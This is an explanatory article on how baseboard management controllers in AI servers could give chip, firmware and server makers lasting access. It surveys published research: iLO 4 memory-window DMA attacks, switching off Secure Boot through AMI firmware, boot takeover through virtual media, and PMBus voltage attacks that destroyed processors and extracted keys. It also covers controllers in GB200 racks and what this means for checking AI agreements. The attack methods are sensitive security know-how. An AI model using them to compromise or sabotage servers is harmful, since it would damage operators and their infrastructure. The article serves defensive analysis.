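# Baseboard management controllers in AI servers as a channel for their makers

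## What is a baseboard management controller?

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on a server's motherboard that administrators use to monitor, restart and reinstall the server remotely. It has its own processor, memory, operating system and network port, and it keeps working when the server's main processors are off or its operating system has crashed. CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, classes BMCs as "trusted components". Nearly every server has one. *Explaining the Baseboard Management Controller or BMC in Servers*, an introduction from the trade site ServeTheHome, reports that in 2018 most vendors put the share in the "high 90's percent".

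Servers that train AI models also have baseboard management controllers, and a company that supplies a controller's software may keep a way into the server after the sale. Most data centres can ignore this problem. It matters more if governments agree to limit AI training and want to check each other's clusters, because they will probably have to do so on servers whose controllers came from someone else.

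### The parts

Engineers call the rest of the server (its main processors, memory and operating system) the host. The controller is a tiny computer compared with the host. Supermicro, an American server maker, uses the AST2600, a chip from the Taiwanese designer ASPEED, on its recent boards. The chip has two ARM cores, a low-power type also used in phones, with 2 to 4 GB of memory and a 1 Gb/s network connection. ServeTheHome compares such a controller to a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board hobbyist computer. The successor chip, which ASPEED Technology (2024) unveiled in June 2024, has four main cores.

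The controller's software is stored in a flash chip, a rewritable memory chip that keeps its contents without power. The host normally has a separate flash chip for its own start-up code. Software that is stored on the board and runs before or beneath any operating system is called firmware. A controller's firmware usually contains a whole operating system of its own. In OpenBMC, the main open-source version, this is a Linux kernel with the tools needed to manage a server, as Frazelle explained in *Opening up the Baseboard Management Controller* (2019).

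The controller keeps running when the server is switched off. An early NEC manual, ManualsLib's *Baseboard Management Controllers (BMC)*, describes a 5-volt standby supply that powers the controller as long as the machine has mains power. The DGX B300, a current NVIDIA AI server with eight graphics processors (GPUs) and a power draw of about 14.5 kW, behaves the same way. Its power button blinks green once a second when the host is off and the controller has started. If fewer than three of the twelve power supplies work, the host cannot boot and only the controller is available.

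The same machine has eight 800 Gb/s ports for traffic between the GPUs of a cluster, and a separate 1 Gb/s copper port for the controller. Reaching a server through the controller's port, bypassing the host's operating system, is called out-of-band access. The cables and switches that join the controllers' ports make up the management network. In the cluster design in NVIDIA's *Management Servers*, all devices connect to such a network at 1 Gb/s. On some server boards, the controller can also share a port with the host, which saves a cable but gives up the separation. For the B300, NVIDIA's *Connecting to DGX B300* recommends an isolated, dedicated management network or, failing that, a separate virtual network for the controllers' traffic.

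The controller is wired to nearly everything in the server, including temperature and voltage sensors, fans and power circuits. It is often also connected to the host's flash chip and, in many designs, to the host's memory. For most of these chips' history, server makers soldered them to the motherboard, but that has begun to change. On the B300, the controller sits on a small replaceable module, so in principle an owner can remove it without replacing the motherboard.

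### Reinstalling a crashed server from another city

If the operating system on an NVIDIA server becomes corrupted while the administrator is several hundred kilometres away, the administrator can follow the procedure in NVIDIA's *Reimaging the System*.

The administrator enters the controller's address in a web browser and logs in. The page loads even though the host has crashed, because it does not depend on the host. It shows sensor readings, basic data on each GPU, event logs, and buttons for power and firmware updates. When the administrator chooses remote control, the server's screen appears in the browser window, and the administrator's keyboard and mouse work as if they were plugged into the server. The controller can send the screen image over the network because its chip usually contains the graphics circuit that draws the host's basic display.

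Next, the administrator selects an image of the new operating system's installation disc on their own computer, and the controller presents it to the host as if it were a disc in a drive. Administrators call this virtual media. The administrator then orders a hard reset, which cuts the host's power and restarts it from the virtual disc. The administrator chooses an installation option from a menu in the browser window, and the installer copies the new system onto the drives. NVIDIA estimates that this takes 15 to 60 minutes, and a slow management network is one reason it can take closer to an hour. The installation erases everything on the operating-system drives, including users' home folders. The host then restarts into the new system and is ready for configuration.

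This job required a password for the controller but not for the old operating system, which could not block or log it. Disk encryption offers limited protection. On a DGX server with an encrypted system drive, someone must type the passphrase at the console at every boot. A remote administrator reaches the console through the controller, so the passphrase passes through it.

Large data centres use these features routinely and could hardly run without them. ServeTheHome notes that when a cloud provider's software needs to reboot one server among thousands, it usually sends an automated call to that server's controller. But the features that let administrators work remotely also give great power to anyone else who controls the chip. When the US National Security Agency published advice on protecting controller firmware (NSA, 2023), Neal Ziring, technical director of its cybersecurity directorate,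 called the firmware "highly privileged" and warned that attackers could use it to control a server while bypassing the usual security tools.

### IPMI, Redfish and the brand names

Automated calls need a common language, and there are two. The older is the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), which Intel (1998) announced with Hewlett-Packard, NEC and Dell in September 1998. It was first meant to let any maker's management software read temperatures, voltages and fan speeds from any maker's hardware, even when the processor was down. Version 1.5 added remote access over serial, modem and local-network connections, as ESJ's *HP, Intel, NEC, Dell Announce Version 1.5 of IPMI Specifications* (2001) reported. IPMI's designers assumed that management networks would be separate and trustworthy, and Frazelle blames that assumption for the protocol's poor security record.

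The newer protocol is Redfish. DMTF (2015), an industry standards body, released version 1.0 in August 2015 with support from most of the large server makers. Redfish does much the same work as IPMI but uses ordinary web technology, so a script can manage a server in roughly the way it would query a website. In Intel's *Joint Message from the IPMI Promoters* (2020), IPMI's original backers ruled out further updates and gave Redfish as an example of a more modern interface. The DGX B300's controller still accepts both protocols, according to the list of network services in NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)*.

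People often call the chip "the IPMI", and server makers have their own names for it. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) sells its controller as iLO (Integrated Lights-Out). Dell's is iDRAC, Lenovo's is XCC (XClarity Controller), and Supermicro mostly uses BMC. These products run different firmware, so a flaw in one may not exist in another. But they are all baseboard management controllers, and Qumulo, a storage company whose software runs on several makers' servers, gives its customers one set of IPMI commands for all of them.

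### Who makes it

Four parties are involved in making and using a controller. A chip designer supplies the processor. ASPEED is the largest, and Frazelle names Nuvoton as the other common source. A firmware supplier writes the software; American Megatrends (AMI), for example, sells a package that many server makers use. The server maker puts the chip and firmware on a board, adapts them and sells the machine. The operator runs the server in a data centre and logs in to the controller.

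One company can fill more than one of these roles. HPE, for example, lists the chip in its newest iLO as its own custom chip. Lenovo's current controller is more typical. Lenovo Press' *Lenovo XClarity Controller 3 (XCC3)* describes an AST2600 running firmware based on OpenBMC, so the chip comes from ASPEED, much of the code from an open project, and the finished product from Lenovo.

This division of labour affects how much each company knows about the firmware. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security researchers examined an AMI firmware package widely used in data centres. They had no source code and had to work backwards from the finished program. NVIDIA sent its findings to AMI, which wrote the fixes and coordinated them across its customers. Although NVIDIA's own servers rely on this kind of software,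 its researchers began in much the same position as outsiders. An operator further down the supply chain will usually know less.

Repairs of this sort reach the controller through what can be called a vendor channel, meaning any lasting way for a chip designer, firmware supplier or server maker to change or query a controller after the sale. Most vendor channels, such as security updates, are benign and useful. The worry is that the same channel could deliver something the operator would not want.

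### Signatures, roots of trust and attestation

The usual protection against unwanted firmware is a digital signature. The maker runs the finished firmware file *m* through a hash function *H*, which reduces it to a short fingerprint *H(m)*, and signs the fingerprint with a secret signing key. Before the device accepts or starts the firmware, it recomputes the fingerprint and uses its copy of the matching public key to check it against the signature. Changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint, so the old signature no longer matches, and nobody can produce a valid new one without the signing key.

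A valid signature shows only that the holder of the key approved the file and that the file has not changed since. It does not show that the file is safe, so a hostile program with a valid signature also passes the check. Whoever holds the key therefore decides what the controller will run, and that is often the server maker rather than the server's owner.

A signature check is software, so an attacker who can rewrite it can make it accept anything. Designers therefore start from a root of trust, a component whose code nobody can change after manufacture and which checks the first firmware the device loads. That firmware checks the next piece, and so on. Not every controller in service has a root of trust. Supermicro lists signed firmware for its controllers generally, but a hardware root of trust only for those with the AST2600. The AST2700, which ServeTheHome's *This is the ASPEED AST2700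 Next-Gen BMC* showed on a sample module in 2025, adds root-of-trust features from a design called Caliptra.

Attestation lets an outsider use this internal check. As the device starts, it records the fingerprint of each piece of firmware it loads. When an outsider sends a request containing a fresh random number, the device returns the fingerprints and the number, signed with a key unique to that device. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old report. The outsider then compares the fingerprints with a list of versions it accepts.

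The recipient of an attestation has to know what the firmware behind each fingerprint does, which takes source code or a great deal of reverse engineering. It also has to believe that the device key is genuine and sits in a chip that works as claimed, and the evidence for that is normally a certificate from the manufacturer. Attestation can therefore show that a controller runs exactly the firmware its maker released, but it is much less useful to someone who doubts the maker.

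### Checking an AI agreement

Those doubts become pressing when states want to check each other's use of AI. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, uses "verification" to mean that one party can establish what another has done. For the most capable AI systems, that could cover how much computing power a developer has and where, what data went into training, or whether the developer ran the safety tests it promised. The Board thinks computing power is among the most promising things to check, because large clusters are physical, hard to hide and possible to count, and one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

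Suppose two states agree that neither will train a model with more than a fixed amount of computation. The state that owns a monitored cluster is the prover, because it has to show that it kept to the limit, and the state that checks is the verifier. In a mutual agreement, each state is the prover for its own clusters and the verifier for the other's. The verifier wants reliable evidence, and the prover wants to supply it without revealing its models, its data or the weak points of its data centres. The Board calls this a trade-off between transparency and security and points out that even basic facts such as location can reveal strategically sensitive information.

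Servers report their own power draw, temperature and processor use, and this telemetry is an obvious source of evidence. On most servers, the baseboard management controller collects much of it. The company that made the controller may be accountable to neither side, or to the wrong one.

If the servers come from a firm in the verifier's country, the prover has reason to fear that the controllers will reveal more than the agreement allows, or could shut the cluster down in a crisis. If they come from a firm in the prover's own country, the verifier has to consider that the firm might help falsify the readings. A supplier in a third country doesn't fully remove either fear, because both states then depend on a company that another government can pressure. Trust is harder to establish when the chip, the firmware and the finished server come from three different jurisdictions, since a state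 might trust one of the suppliers and not the others.

The Board's brief does not discuss management controllers, but it does cover the general problem. The Board wrote that between rivals, several states would have to audit the hardware and software jointly before anyone could be confident that it contained no secret "backdoors". When the Board surveyed expert opinion, it found wide disagreement about whether verification built into hardware could work between states. Optimists expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists thought it could not be done at all.

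## What can the controller do to the server it manages?

Researchers have used baseboard management controllers to read and change a host's memory, disable a safeguard in its firmware, get into its operating system during start-up, and destroy its processor. No study did all of this on one machine, and not every board has the wiring for it.

In most of these experiments, the researchers first broke into the controller through a software flaw. The makers have since fixed many of those flaws. Once inside, however, the researchers used connections and functions that the controller needs for its ordinary work, and security updates usually leave those in place. A company that can sign the controller's firmware doesn't need a flaw to get in, so what the researchers did after breaking in is the relevant evidence of what such a company could do.

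New flaws also keep turning up. In *Lights Out*, Moore (2026) examined controller firmware from 40 vendors with the help of language models and confirmed 123 flaws. Moore also scanned about 130,000 management devices on companies' internal networks. Previously known flaws and settings would have let an intruder into 8% of them without a password, and the new findings raised that share to 29%. Moore says getting from the controller into the host is still the hardest step.

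### Reading and writing the host's memory

Network cards, drives and other devices can use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write the host's memory without going through its processor. DMA normally runs over PCI Express, the main high-speed link between the parts of a server. A controller connected to PCI Express can also use DMA if it has the right circuit.

The best-documented case is iLO 4, the controller in HPE's ProLiant Gen8 and Gen9 servers. Périgaud, Gazet and Czarny reverse-engineered its firmware and presented the results in *Subverting your server through its BMC* (2018). *Riding the lightning* (2019), their summary that also covers iLO 5, puts the effort at more than 200 days.

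The team got in through the controller's web server, which didn't check the length of one field in incoming requests. Anyone who could reach that web server over the network could skip the login and run their own code. The team reported the flaw in February 2017, and HPE fixed it that May.

The team then looked for a way to reach the host from the controller. Some of the firmware's log messages concerned hardware errors that Windows records in the host's memory, so the controller had to have some way of reading that memory. The team found that it uses a 16 MB window onto the host's physical memory. The controller can move the window to other addresses and can write through it as well as read, which is far more access than it needs to collect error reports.

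In a demonstration, the researchers altered the kernel, the core of the operating system, on a running, fully updated Ubuntu host. They could then run commands on the host with full administrator rights and read the results, without needing an account or a restart. According to Moore, the host's operating system cannot detect this kind of access.

Synacktiv's *Using your BMC as a DMA device* describes a follow-up in which PCILeech, a tool for inspecting and changing a computer's memory through DMA, used the same path. The tool took 2 minutes and 38 seconds to find the Linux kernel, without being given its location, and insert a new module into it. Copying memory was slow, at about 1 MB/s. At that rate, copying a server's 2 TB of memory would take 23 days, and the contents would change many times in the meantime. But an attacker may need only an encryption key, which is often just a few dozen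 bytes long. The hardware can also copy faster than 1 MB/s, because the demonstration was slowed by sending its data through the controller's web server.

Such an intruder is hard to remove. iLO 4 had no hardware root of trust and did not check the signature of its first-stage loader at startup, so the team could install altered firmware in the controller's own flash chip, which reinstalling the host's operating system does not overwrite. An implant called iLOBleed later infected the same chip on real servers.

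HPE gave the next model, iLO 5, a hardware root of trust to prevent this, but the team got past it. The early stages checked signatures properly, but the code that checked the last and largest piece of firmware could accept it without a valid signature. HPE released a fix in October 2018, less than two months after the report. Older versions still had valid signatures, so an attacker could try to reinstall the flawed code. HPE added an optional block on downgrades that December. Périgaud and colleagues considered it a partial answer, because someone with physical access to the flash chip, for instance in the supply chain, can get around it. *HPE iLO 5 security* (Gazet, Périgaud and Czarny, 2021) reports that HPE shipped new iLO 5 firmware in encrypted form from early 2020. Encryption also makes the firmware harder for outsiders to inspect.

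It is less clear how far the memory result extends to other makers. In *The Unbearable Lightness of BMC*, Soler and Waisman (2018) found no DMA path on the Dell system they tested. In *iDRACKAR*, Iooss (2019) examined another Dell server component by component for the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI. By April 2019 Iooss had not found a path either, but had not explained the role of one small processor close to the PCI Express bus. Moore nevertheless lists Dell's controller as one from which a researcher has read host memory, and credits Iooss's talk at the conference that published the article. Perhaps Iooss found the path between writing the article and giving the talk.

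ASPEED's chips matter more than Dell's older ones because so many makers use them. The AST2500 and AST2600 contain a suitable circuit, an engine that moves data between the controller and the host by DMA. *Add XDMA Engine Driver* (Jeffery, 2020) discusses Linux code for it. Moore found this route harder than the one on iLO 4, because an intruder has to undo protections in the chip and then restart the host. A recent Supermicro board with the AST2600 was more difficult still. These obstacles would probably hinder a firmware supplier much less, since the supplier's own code sets up the chip every time it starts.

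### Rewriting the firmware that starts the host

An administrator can use the controller to repair a server that no longer boots, if the controller is connected to the host's flash chip. NVIDIA's security researchers tested this connection in their study of AMI's firmware, which they presented at DEF CON in August 2023. The conference's entry for the talk, *Breaking BMC* (2023), identifies the firmware as MegaRAC.

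The researchers found 18 flaws and wrote working exploits for nine. The firmware encrypted its users' passwords but stored the keys next to them. Another flaw let an intruder run code on the controller without logging in. The firmware also lacked most of the defences that ordinary operating systems have had for years against such errors.

The most important discovery for the host was a function that reads and writes its flash chip directly. The team used it to change the host's stored settings and switch off Secure Boot, the feature that stops a host from starting an operating system without an accepted signature. NVIDIA says the team tested this and confirmed that it worked. With Secure Boot off, the server will start system software that has been tampered with.

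Replacing the firmware's code would go further than changing its settings, because the code runs before the operating system and survives a reinstallation of it. Some hosts have their own root of trust, which rejects altered code at the next start. Settings are harder to protect this way because the owner has to be able to change them, so the code's signature does not normally cover them.

The makers deliberately gave the controller much of this access. Moore collected the management commands that affect the host from the firmware of 19 vendors and found 1,498 entries. Of these, 252 belong to the deepest level, which includes the processor's internals, the host's memory and its flash chip. Another 405 concern firmware settings, the boot order and firmware passwords. Moore did not establish for all of the devices which commands they carry out and for which users.

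### Taking over the boot

The remote keyboard and virtual disc that let an administrator reinstall a server can also be used to tamper with it. Both appear to the host as ordinary USB devices. The controller can usually set the boot order too, so whoever commands it can restart the host into a different operating system. This requires only a valid login or control of the controller's firmware, not a flaw or a DMA circuit.

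Security testers relied on this method long before anyone found the memory window. Périgaud and colleagues quote a typical test-report finding that the factory password still worked on an iLO, so an attacker could restart the server from an external disc image and steal unencrypted data. Soler and Waisman describe a version for Dell servers, in which the virtual disc plants a backdoor in the installed Windows or Linux system. NVIDIA's researchers used the remote keyboard to change the host's start-up options and got a command line without any of the host's passwords. Secure Boot was off on that machine. If it had been on, they could have turned it off in the firmware's settings menu, unless a password protected the menu.

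The restart is the drawback for an attacker because it interrupts whatever the server is doing. Soler and Waisman call their methods "very noisy", and the noise was one reason Périgaud and colleagues looked for a route through memory. In a large cluster, an extra restart may not stand out because servers restart for many ordinary reasons.

A patient attacker could also wait for a scheduled restart. When a Dell server starts, according to Moore, its controller supplies the host with virtual disk volumes, and the host runs software from them before the operating system loads. Dell designed the product this way. Anyone who takes over the controller can put other software on those volumes.

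### Changing the processor's voltage

A processor gets its power from a voltage regulator on the motherboard and uses a dedicated link to request the voltage it needs. Many server regulators have a second input, the Power Management Bus (PMBus), for monitoring and adjustment. On some boards, the controller can use this bus to send commands that override the processor's request.

Chen and Oswald (2023), in *PMFault*, tried this on the X11SSL-CF, a widely used Supermicro board with an Intel Xeon processor rated for at most 1.52 V. They raised the voltage to about 2.84 V for roughly a thousandth of a second. Two such pulses destroyed the processor. They repeated the test on a second, identical processor and then stopped, "for environmental and financial reasons".

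Too little voltage is more useful to a spy. A processor that gets slightly less voltage than it needs may keep running but make occasional arithmetic errors, and an error in the right calculation can expose a secret. Chen and Oswald targeted a program inside an SGX enclave, a protected area on Intel processors that even the operating system should not be able to read. The program was signing data with an RSA key, whose secret consists of two large prime numbers. To save time, such programs often calculate a signature in two halves, one for each prime. If an error spoils only one half, the faulty signature is still correct with respect to the other prime, and an attacker can then work out both primes with simple arithmetic.

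The two researchers made 253 attempts in about nine hours. They caused an error in 194 and recovered the key in 66, or 26% of all attempts. Intel had blocked a similar attack by disabling a voltage control inside the processor, but that did not stop this one because the commands went straight to the regulator.

Two other Supermicro boards of the same generation crashed when Chen and Oswald lowered the voltage. The next generation, the X12, resisted the attack. Its controller accepts only signed firmware and filters the commands users can send to the regulator. This protects well against outsiders, but the holder of the signing key could release firmware without the filter. Chen and Oswald think signatures may not be enough to prevent the destructive attack, and recommend regulators with a hard-wired voltage limit.

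They did not test any AI servers, so their results don't show that a current training cluster has the same weakness. A controller can also do harm within the normal electrical limits. Moore found commands in six vendors' firmware that can lower an AMD processor's power limit or slow down the host's memory. The server would keep working, but more slowly, and its owner might have trouble finding out why.

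### Which protections help

The main defence against unwanted DMA is the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), a circuit between the devices and the memory. It uses a table of the memory each device may access, and it can block access to the rest. AMD's *Input-Output Memory Management Unit (IOMMU)* lists preventing unauthorised DMA among the unit's purposes, and Moore notes that a host with its IOMMU configured this way can block a controller's DMA.

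How well the IOMMU protects the host's memory from the controller depends largely on its configuration. Huang's *An Introduction to IOMMU Infrastructure in the Linux Kernel* distinguishes a translation mode, in which devices have to go through the IOMMU's translation table, from a pass-through mode, which gives up that protection for speed. Timing also matters, because the controller is already running when the host starts. In 2016 a contributor to the coreboot mailing-list thread *DMA protection?* explained that coreboot, which is open-source host firmware, left the IOMMU unconfigured until Linux took over. Host firmware can close this gap by setting up the IOMMU itself, as Intel's *Using IOMMU for DMA Protection in UEFI* describes. Older methods of blocking DMA are cruder. One covers only two regions of memory and treats all devices alike.

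Even a strict table has exceptions, because the host's firmware can reserve regions of memory that particular devices must always be able to reach. According to *Linux IOMMU Support*, in the Linux kernel documentation, the operating system is expected to allow this access. Someone who can rewrite the host's firmware through the controller could therefore add an exception for the controller. Moore also warns that on servers running virtual machines, the entries that give devices access to a virtual machine's memory can give the controller access too.

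The IOMMU checks only DMA. Writes to the flash chip, keystrokes and voltage commands reach the host by other routes.

Memory encryption works without such a table. The processor encrypts data before writing it to memory, using a key that stays inside the chip, so a device that reads the memory directly gets only scrambled data. Confidential computing builds on this to let people run a program or a whole virtual machine on a host whose operator they don't trust, and attestation shows them which software has started. This largely prevents spying on the protected program or virtual machine through DMA, and restarting the host into another operating system doesn't reveal its contents either.

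Chen and Oswald extracted a key from SGX, a form of confidential computing, by manipulating the processor's supply voltage. Attestation could not have revealed the attack to the key's owner, because it covers neither the controller's firmware nor the board's wiring. They think the long-term fix belongs inside the processor package, for example a circuit that monitors the incoming voltage.

Chen and Oswald did not test newer schemes such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines, so it is uncertain how much of this applies to them. They mention that in 2021 other researchers attacked an earlier AMD scheme and extracted keys by disturbing the voltage of AMD's security processor, but those researchers needed physical access to the server. No form of encryption prevents someone from switching the server off or destroying its processor.

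Full-disk encryption helps against a boot takeover. It would have prevented the thefts in the testers' reports, and NVIDIA's researchers could read files on their host partly because its disk was unencrypted. But while a server is running, its disk key is in memory, and *PicoDMA* (jsandin, 2019) lists such keys among the things DMA attacks can recover. In *Defeating NotPetya from your iLO4*, Czarny, Gazet and Guinet (2019) fetched the key that the NotPetya ransomware had left in memory after encrypting a server's disk. They read it through the iLO 4 memory window and used it to decrypt the disk. The owner's disk key would be just as exposed, and so is a passphrase typed through the remote console.

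A firmware password stops an intruder with a remote keyboard from opening the settings menu and turning off Secure Boot. It may not stop an intruder who can write to the flash chip, since NVIDIA's researchers changed the same setting on the chip without using the menu. On some servers, the controller has commands for the firmware passwords.

None of these protections covers all four powers.

| Power | Evidence | What limits it |
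|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing host memory | Périgaud and colleagues on HPE's iLO 4; harder on ASPEED chips, according to Moore | A strictly configured IOMMU; memory encryption, for protected programs only |
| Rewriting host firmware and settings | NVIDIA switched off Secure Boot through AMI's firmware | A root of trust in the host rejects altered code, but usually not altered settings |
| Taking over the boot | NVIDIA, by remote keyboard; Soler and Waisman describe a virtual-disc version | Secure Boot with a firmware password; disk encryption protects stored data; the restart is visible |
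| Changing the processor's voltage | Chen and Oswald destroyed two processors and extracted keys on a Supermicro X11 board | A hard-wired limit in the regulator against destruction; voltage monitoring inside the processor against key theft; command filters, if the firmware's supplier is honest |

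## What more can controllers reach in an AI server?

In a current NVIDIA rack, controllers can slow down or reset the GPUs, deliver their firmware, restart the switches that connect them and cut power to the whole rack. A GB200 NVL72, a rack that joins 72 GPUs into something close to a single large computer, has about 80 controllers, while an ordinary server usually has one. Public documents do not establish whether a controller can read a GPU's memory directly.

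### From the rack manager down to the GPUs

NVIDIA (2025) describes its version of this rack in the *DGX GB200 User Guide*. The rack has eighteen flat drawers, called compute trays, each with two main processors, four GPUs and its own operating system. Nine more trays hold the NVLink switches, which carry data between the GPUs at up to 1.8 TB/s per GPU. Power shelves convert the mains supply to about 50 volts and feed all the trays through a shared metal bar. The rack draws about 120 kW, so its main chips need liquid cooling. The newer GB300 NVL72 needs up to 142 kW, according to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*.

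A rack manager sits at the top of the management tree. In NVIDIA's design, this is Base Command Manager, a program that runs on a separate computer and reaches the rack over the management network. Two Ethernet switches in the rack connect that network to the trays' controllers. Other companies also sell rack managers, and AMI's *Solutions for Data Centers* advertises one that can update the firmware of every device in a rack from a single place. That saves a lot of work, but anyone who takes over the rack manager can reach all the controllers below it at once.

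Each compute tray has a main controller with its own 1 Gb/s port. A second controller under it, the Host Management Controller (HMC), manages the boards that carry the processors and GPUs. Despite its name, the HMC is not part of the host. In NVIDIA's examples, commands for the HMC go to the main controller's network address, so anyone who controls the main controller is well placed to send or block those commands.

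The tray also has two BlueField-3 cards, which are network cards with their own processors. Each card has a controller and a management port. The cards connect the tray to its storage and to the network from which it gets operating-system updates. A card's controller manages the card that carries this traffic, but that doesn't mean it can read the traffic.

Each of the nine switch trays has a controller too. NVIDIA's manual for it lists resets, attestation and firmware updates among its functions. Each NVLink switch has one port for every GPU in the rack, so restarting one switch tray would disturb all 72 GPUs.

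The last controllers in the tree are in the power shelves. According to *Management options*, Lenovo's guide to its GB300 rack, each shelf has a "Power Management Controller" that monitors the shelf's health, manages power and accepts firmware updates. It does a similar job to a BMC, but Lenovo doesn't call it one, which makes the controllers harder to count.

### Are there really 81?

Counting the controllers in NVIDIA's guide, without the power shelves, gives 81.

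| Location in a DGX GB200 rack | Calculation | Controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Main controllers on compute trays | 18 × 1 | 18 |
| HMCs on compute trays | 18 × 1 | 18 |
| BlueField-3 network cards | 18 × 2 | 36 |
| NVLink switch trays | 9 × 1 | 9 |
| Total | | 81 |

ASPEED has also used this number. Quartr's *ASPEED Technology (5274) Investor presentation summary* (2026), an automatic summary of slides that probably date from 2024, gives up to 81 controllers per NVL72 rack. But a second Quartr summary, of slides for the second quarter of 2024, gives 87, and ASPEED repeated that number in November 2024 (Taipei Times, 2024). In May 2025 the company told reporters that a GB300 rack typically has 71 and that GB200 racks have a similar number (Taipei Times, 2025).

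Differences in equipment probably explain part of the gap. A GB300 compute tray has one BlueField-3 card instead of two, according to NVIDIA's *Manual Addition of GB200/GB300 Rack Entries*. That reduces the count to 63, and adding the rack's eight power shelves brings it to exactly 71. The match may be a coincidence, because the same method gives 89 for the DGX GB200, which matches none of ASPEED's figures. Buyers can also order these racks with different network cards.

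The count of 81 is sound for one configuration, and the count for this family of racks ranges from roughly 60 to 90. ASPEED expected these chips to bring in 80% of its revenue in 2025, so it has a reason to prefer high numbers, but NVIDIA's documents support a count of about this size. For racks with the older H100 GPUs, ASPEED gave a figure of 12 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Those racks had no fixed number of servers, so the comparison is rough, but the increase is at least fourfold whichever figures are used.

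The successor, Vera Rubin, appears to keep the same structure. *ARM* (Shannon, 2025), a proposed addition to the Linux kernel, describes a controller board for NVIDIA's "VR144NVL" platform that uses ASPEED's AST2600. The GB200's controller, for which NVIDIA engineer Thai had submitted similar code, has the same chip. *Correct event supported check in nsmEventConfig* (Yadav), a change to NVIDIA's management software, includes a log from a machine named "vr-nvl-hmc", so the new platform probably still has an HMC. The number of controllers may rise again. AMI writes in *The $7 Trillion Control Problem* that network cards such as NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 increasingly come with their own controllers, though AMI sells controller firmware and so benefits from this trend.

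### The side links to the accelerators

Redfish commands reach the tray over the management network. Inside the tray, the controllers communicate with GPUs and other devices mostly through small links separate from the fast connections that carry the AI workload. Three standard protocols handle most of the communication on these links, and Arm (2024) defines all three in its requirements for server makers.

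The Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP) delivers messages, gives each device an address and works over several kinds of wiring. DMTF's *MCTP and PLDM Enhancements for OCP Use Cases* compares MCTP's role inside a machine to that of TCP/IP on the internet. The Platform Level Data Model (PLDM) defines what many of the messages mean, for example that a number is a particular GPU's temperature in degrees Celsius. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) handles attestation, in which the GPU reports to the controller.

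The most detailed public account of how these protocols apply to GPUs is *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, a draft by Blocker, Bodner and other engineers at NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google. They wrote it for the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs. The draft requires a plug-in accelerator card to report its temperature, power draw and health, with sensor readings available every second. The controller can also set a power cap, reset the card's own management controller or return it to its default settings, and install new firmware. The engineers plan to add debug logs and larger "support dumps" for diagnosing faults.

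Blocker and colleagues expect a board with several GPUs to have its own management controller, which accepts Redfish commands from above and sends urgent readings such as temperature over a side link. DMTF's *GPU Profile Use Cases* shows the same arrangement, with an "Accelerator Management Controller" between the server's main controller and the GPUs. The HMC has this role in NVIDIA's racks.

For such boards, the draft also lets an engineer use Redfish to inject an error at a chosen address in a GPU's memory and check that the system handles it properly. An error that the hardware cannot correct would probably crash the program using that memory. NVIDIA (2025) lists a fix in its GB300 release notes for failures that could follow large numbers of GPU error injections. Current racks therefore have the function in some form, although the controller may not be able to trigger it.

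NVIDIA adds its own protocol, NVIDIA System Management (NSM), which also runs over MCTP. Aghera (2025) describes the NVIDIA message format as an extension of the OCP design in *History log of /openbmc/dbus-sensors/src/nvidia-gpu/OcpMctpVdm.cpp*, and uses it to read a GPU's temperature. NVIDIA's *Overview of nsmtool* describes a program that sends NSM messages from the controller to read temperature and power, get and set power limits, run diagnostics, change a device's configuration and manage its firmware. The management software that Yadav changed is set to poll the most important sensors every 150 milliseconds and some measurements of GPU activity every second.

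These readings are only as reliable as evidence of what a cluster is doing as the firmware that reports them. NVIDIA's GB300 release notes list fixes for two accidental reporting errors. HMC firmware had displayed GB200 on GB300 systems, and a wrong threshold had triggered overheating warnings for GPUs at normal temperatures. Someone writing firmware to deceive could presumably choose errors that served their purpose better. An operator can also erase the event logs of both the HMC and the main controller with ordinary commands, so an empty log is weak evidence that nothing happened.

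Power limits are probably the easiest of these functions to misuse without being noticed. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* describes power-management software that uses the controllers to set limits for whole nodes and for individual GPUs, processors and memory. Operators use these limits to stay within a building's electricity supply. A hostile controller could use them to slow a training run, much as the commands Moore found could slow a single host. A forced restart would be more obvious but could delay the run more, since a large job may have to resume from its last saved checkpoint.

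### Can a controller read a GPU's memory?

During training, a GPU's memory holds parts of the model and the data being processed, which the owner most wants to keep secret. The memory window on HPE's iLO 4 gave access to the host's memory, so that experiment doesn't show whether a controller can reach a GPU's memory.

The OCP draft's commands for sensors, settings, firmware and error injection do not include one for reading the contents of memory. This is some evidence against a direct route to memory, because a general-purpose memory reader has no obvious place in routine management. But the planned support dumps could still expose some of it, since crash dumps on other computers often contain pieces of memory and the draft does not define what a GPU's dump would contain.

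Outsiders cannot tell from what NVIDIA has published whether its own protocol includes a command to read GPU memory. The description of nsmtool lists a category of diagnostic commands and says that users can send raw messages the tool doesn't yet support. It links to a specification that explains those messages, but the specification is on NVIDIA's SharePoint site and is not public.

A controller may also be able to reach GPU memory indirectly. If it takes over the host, it can use the host's software to read that memory, unless the owner has turned on the GPUs' confidential-computing mode and the mode works as intended. NVIDIA's GPUDirect RDMA also lets network cards move data straight into and out of GPU memory, which speeds up training across many machines. A controller that could replace a card's firmware might be able to misuse this access, but the card should reject firmware that its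 maker has not signed.

The same limit applies to firmware for the GPUs. In the GB300 release, NVIDIA supplies it in a signed package together with firmware for the HMC and the host. A company that controls only the tray's main controller can deliver, delay or refuse this package, but should not be able to alter it. NVIDIA can change the GPU firmware because it writes and signs that firmware itself. A secret memory command in the controller would therefore add little to what NVIDIA could already do, but much more to what a tray maker or a supplier of controller firmware could do.

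### Why operators can't just remove them

Liquid cooling is one reason controllers can reach more in an AI server. A leak can damage expensive electronics in a rack that draws more than 100 kW, so it has to be detected quickly. The controller on an NVLink switch tray reads leak sensors and sends alerts over Redfish. The GB300 rack has leak detection at both the tray and rack levels. AMI advertises that its rack manager can react to a leak in under a second, without waiting for a remote server.

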